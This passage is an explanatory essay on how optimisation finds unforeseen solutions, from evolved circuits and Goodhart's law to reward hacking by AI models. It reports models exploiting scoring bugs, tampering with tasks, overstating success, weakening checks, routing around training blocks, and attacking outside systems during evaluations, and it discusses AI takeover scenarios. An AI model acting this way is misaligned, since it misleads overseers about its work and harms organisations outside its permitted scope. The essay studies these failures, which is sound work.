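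The score made this possible in two ways. A handful of transistors is so unlikely to oscillate by chance that Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. The computer also sampled each output for only two milliseconds, and a stray radio signal could look steady enough over that time to score well.

Layzell had considered outside interference from British mains electricity, which hums at 50 hertz, so he arranged the score to give no credit for frequencies at or below 60 hertz. The search found another outside signal at a higher frequency. A list of possible problems that included mains hum would have looked thorough, even if it omitted this signal.

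Other circuits depended on the laboratory in ways that would be hard to list in advance. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave them a path to zero volts. Some stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Simulation would not have revealed these dependencies, because experimenters simulate only what they think is relevant. When the researchers simulated the successful oscillators, including the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

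Both laboratory experiments came from one university and deliberately gave the search unusual freedom. They don't show how often a search ends this way, but they do show that this can happen without intelligence or ill will, because the computer only kept whatever scored well.

### Yudkowsky on unforeseen maxima

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the same thing will happen with advanced AI, with much higher stakes. The entry *Unforeseen maximum* on Arbital, a website where he set out many of his ideas, gives the argument in steps.

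1. A programmer wants good outcomes, measured by V, and considers giving the AI a simpler goal, U.
2. Among the options the programmer can think of, the one that scores best on U is also good by V.
3. The programmer concludes that an AI pursuing U will choose that option.
4. But the AI searches a larger set of options, and that set contains one that scores higher on U and is poor or disastrous by V.

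The standard example is an AI that has to produce smiles. Its programmer expects it to make people happy, but it could produce far more smiles per kilogram of matter by making tiny molecular smiley faces.

At a 2009 conference, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should seek gains in compression by continually finding shorter descriptions of what it senses. He thought this would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could achieve larger gains with a device that encrypts a long run of ones or zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the AI received the key, which would let it compress them to almost nothing. Nobody built such an AI, so the exchange shows only that a capable researcher could overlook an option that a listener found within minutes.

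Arbital's entry *Edge instantiation* gives another reason to expect strange results. On many kinds of problem, the best-scoring option tends to lie at an extreme edge of what is possible. For example, if a system is scored on the number of smiles it produces and nothing in the score concerns their size, it will make them whatever size allows the most smiles.

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests why people overlook such options. Someone with a stuck jar never considers dynamite, perhaps because people search only among methods they would be willing to use. They may also confuse "this would increase U" with "this is the best way to increase U". The entry describes this account as psychologizing and notes a problem with the first suggestion, since chess players do look for moves they would hate their opponent to make. No experiment directly supports the explanation. It is still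 worth checking written predictions for the confusion about "best". An author who says a system will do X because X raises its score has to explain why nothing else raises it more.

The fourth step matters most, but its weak point is that it treats the AI as something that pursues U across every option it can find. Developers of current AI models instead use a score to reward outputs during training, which makes similar outputs more likely later. This can only reinforce behaviour that the model has already tried. A model trained this way might acquire habits without pursuing the score itself. The evidence on how far that holds is mixed so far.

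### When a measure stops working

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the simplest, a measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest measurement also favors high errors. Similarly, a client who always hires the contractor with the shortest estimate will tend to choose one who underestimated the time needed.

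Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal version of Goodhart's law concerns exceptional conditions more directly. A measure may track the goal well in ordinary conditions but badly at the extremes, and selecting for a high measurement moves the system towards the extremes. They describe two forms of this failure.

In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the measure simplifies it. Suppose that *x* kilograms of fertiliser raise the value of a crop by 10*x* − 0.1*x*² pounds. A farmer who has only used up to 5 kilograms will find that 10*x* fits well, because the second term subtracts at most £2.50 from £50. A program that maximises 10*x* will recommend as much fertiliser as is available. The true gain peaks at £250 with 50 kilograms and falls to zero at 100. At 200 kilograms, the farmer loses £2,000 while the measure shows a gain of £2,000.

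The second form is a change in regime, where the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design limit. No amount of data from calm days would reveal this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than random error because the change can be sharp. A system avoids these effects if it produces typical outputs instead of optimising too hard.

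Whether these effects make a search harmful depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Where huge gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can damage the goal. In milder cases, the extra effort is only useless. A forecaster should therefore ask how wrong the measure could be in its worst cases, since its average accuracy is a poor guide to them. Unfortunately, past data are least informative about those cases.

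### Removing assumptions

If a search can reach states that nobody imagined, trying to imagine more of them may not be enough. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, offers an alternative drawn from computer security. Suppose a program accepts one-kilobyte inputs. There are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might. The character who explains this adds that selection matters more than hostility, since any process that favours odd states can reach them.

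The dialogue then compares two ways to protect a file of passwords. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines a thief, hides the file, encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Adding more hidden keys helps less and less, because a thief who can read one part of the disk can probably read the others, which is another common-cause failure. A programmer with what the security expert Bruce Schneier called the security mindset tries not to depend on the file staying secret. The computer can store a scrambled version of each password that it can check but cannot turn back into the original, so it matters much less whether anyone reads the file.

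For AI, this means permitting only approved actions instead of forbidding known bad ones. It also means building systems that pause themselves after a set amount of change, so that nobody has to guess how fast they could change or whether an operator would react in time. Layzell's 60-hertz rule banned one known bad case. A metal box that blocked all radio signals would have come closer to removing the assumption, but it would not have stopped the soldering iron from affecting the circuits through the power supply.

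The advice has a drawback that gets little attention in the dialogue. A system restricted to approved actions can't find the unexpected good solutions that are often the reason for using a search. Thompson's circuit was remarkably small because he had not restricted it. Some AI researchers also doubt that lessons from computer security carry over to machine learning, where developers shape the system instead of defending it against an outside attacker.

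### Models that pass a test without doing the task

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied AI models trained against an imperfect measure of quality. It set aside the more worrying cases, in which a model manipulates the measure, because it judged its models not powerful enough to do this. It warned that its results might no longer hold once models could.

By mid-2025, some models were getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the set-up of the task, according to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Researchers call this reward hacking. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users did not want them, so they did not seem to have misunderstood the task.

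Asking models not to cheat did not reliably help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, reprints METR's figures for one task. The model reward hacked in 80% of attempts under the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. All the figures in the table are multiples of five, which suggests few attempts, so the rise to 95% may be chance.

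The survey collects many later cases. One was harmless. OpenAI wanted to give its models a "nerdy" personality and trained a second model to reward it. That model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing them up. Others matter more to anyone who relies on test results:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks.
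- Cursor, a company that sells programming tools, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a well-known programming test. It judged that in 63% of the successes the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
- METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same system, and did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

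Rogero also describes cheating outside tests. Transluce, a research group, examined records of people using AI for real programming work and found cases where models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the records contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

MIRI has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, so its choice of examples may be one-sided, though its survey does include some contrary results. Cursor's study and one other found that more capable models generally cheat more, each with one model family as an exception, while a third study found that they cheat less. These results don't yet establish that the problem grows with capability, though the methods of cheating have become more elaborate.

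Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the model o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. The model favoured what the program would reward, and more strongly the longer it had trained. This is evidence that models come to aim at the score rather than only acquire habits, which favours Yudkowsky's picture, but it comes from one model in an artificial set-up.

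Anyone who had asked "Could the model reach the answers, or the program that marks them?" would have found many of these exploits in advance, so those exploits pass the same fairness test as the Ariane 5 overflow. But closing one route does not necessarily stop a model from looking for another. When the Qwen team blocked certain ways of reaching an outside code repository during training, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

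### Evaluations that were not isolated

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In August, METR published an investigation of a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. In both cases, the people running the tests believed the models were isolated from the outside world.

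That belief was a reasonable default assumption about a closed test environment, but it needed a written record of what would show it to be false, and someone to look for that evidence. According to Rogero, who cites a conference talk, OpenAI's models had been misusing an internal system for more than two months before it crashed in early July and the company noticed. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the agents had found another way to use the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed shortly afterwards.

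The models' motive is less clear than the sequence of events. Rogero writes that they were apparently trying to cheat on their tests, while METR's investigators thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. The difference may not matter much to a forecaster, because in either case the evaluation's planners had expected the agents to work on the assigned problem and had not anticipated that they would investigate the scoring system.

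### Plans without a hitch

People who worry about AI can make the same error in the other direction, by overlooking what could disrupt an AI's plan. In some accounts of an AI catastrophe, a system hides its intentions, gathers resources for months and then succeeds with a single action, without a late supplier or anyone disconnecting equipment. Like schedules affected by the planning fallacy, these accounts describe only the case in which everything goes as planned.

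As with delays in a project, small risks add up. A plan with ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance of working succeeds only about 35% of the time. But a capable system could notice a failure and try something else. If it can repair half of its failures, each step works 95% of the time and the plan about 60% of the time. It could also choose a plan with fewer steps, and many systems may be making attempts. Somebody who tells the story should say which steps could fail and what the system would do then, but the calculation doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely.

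The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's agents found a second route after losing the first, but a crash they caused gave them away. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 made 18 attempts to recover the answer key to a web research test, and 16 failed. More generally, the evolved circuits suggest that a solution that exploits unmodelled conditions can also depend on them, as Thompson's circuit depended on the temperature of his laboratory. A system that has searched in one setting may overlook conditions that matter in another.

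Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader version of this objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise buildings and work around it. They argue that a new method has little effect until it becomes a useful product and organisations then change their habits, rules and staff. They expect this to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that a system that pursued its goals in a harmfully literal way would ever get control of anything important, because it would first have to prove reliable in less critical work.

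Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from Yudkowsky on the last point. Arbital's entry on unforeseen maxima warns that a system may behave well during development because its harmful options are not yet available to it, just as the firm's short trials would have missed the double-booked drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that bad behaviour often shows up early, as reward hacking did. But their argument depends on organisations responding to what they see, and OpenAI's agents still reached Hugging Face after the company had discovered and repaired the first problem. Practical obstacles slow the spread of a technology through offices and hospitals, but they offer less protection against a system already connected to other computers.

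### Which way the forecasts missed

Forgetting obstacles should lead forecasters to predict faster AI progress than actually occurs, while forgetting what a search can find should lead them to predict slower progress. Published forecasts have erred in both directions.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Its authors later graded its early predictions and found that events had moved at about 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held, an event the scenario put in April 2027 would happen between December 2027 and May 2028. The ratio may not hold, and the authors graded their own work, but most forecasters don't publish dated forecasts and then grade them.

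The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, has found the opposite error. In its 2022 tournament, domain experts put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and forecasters with strong records put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent results that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models.

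These findings are compatible, because *AI 2027* predicted such fast progress that 70% of its pace is still faster than most experts expected. They also provide little evidence about which kind of omission is more common, because a forecaster can underestimate progress out of a general distrust of bold claims, without overlooking any particular condition.

Reward hacking further complicates the comparison, since some of the progress that experts failed to predict may be models passing tests without doing the task. This is unlikely to explain the Olympiad result, because the problems were new and people marked the written proofs, but it could explain part of the gains on programming tests with published solutions. AI forecasters should therefore separately forecast the test score and how often the system does the same work when it cannot access the answers or the marking program.
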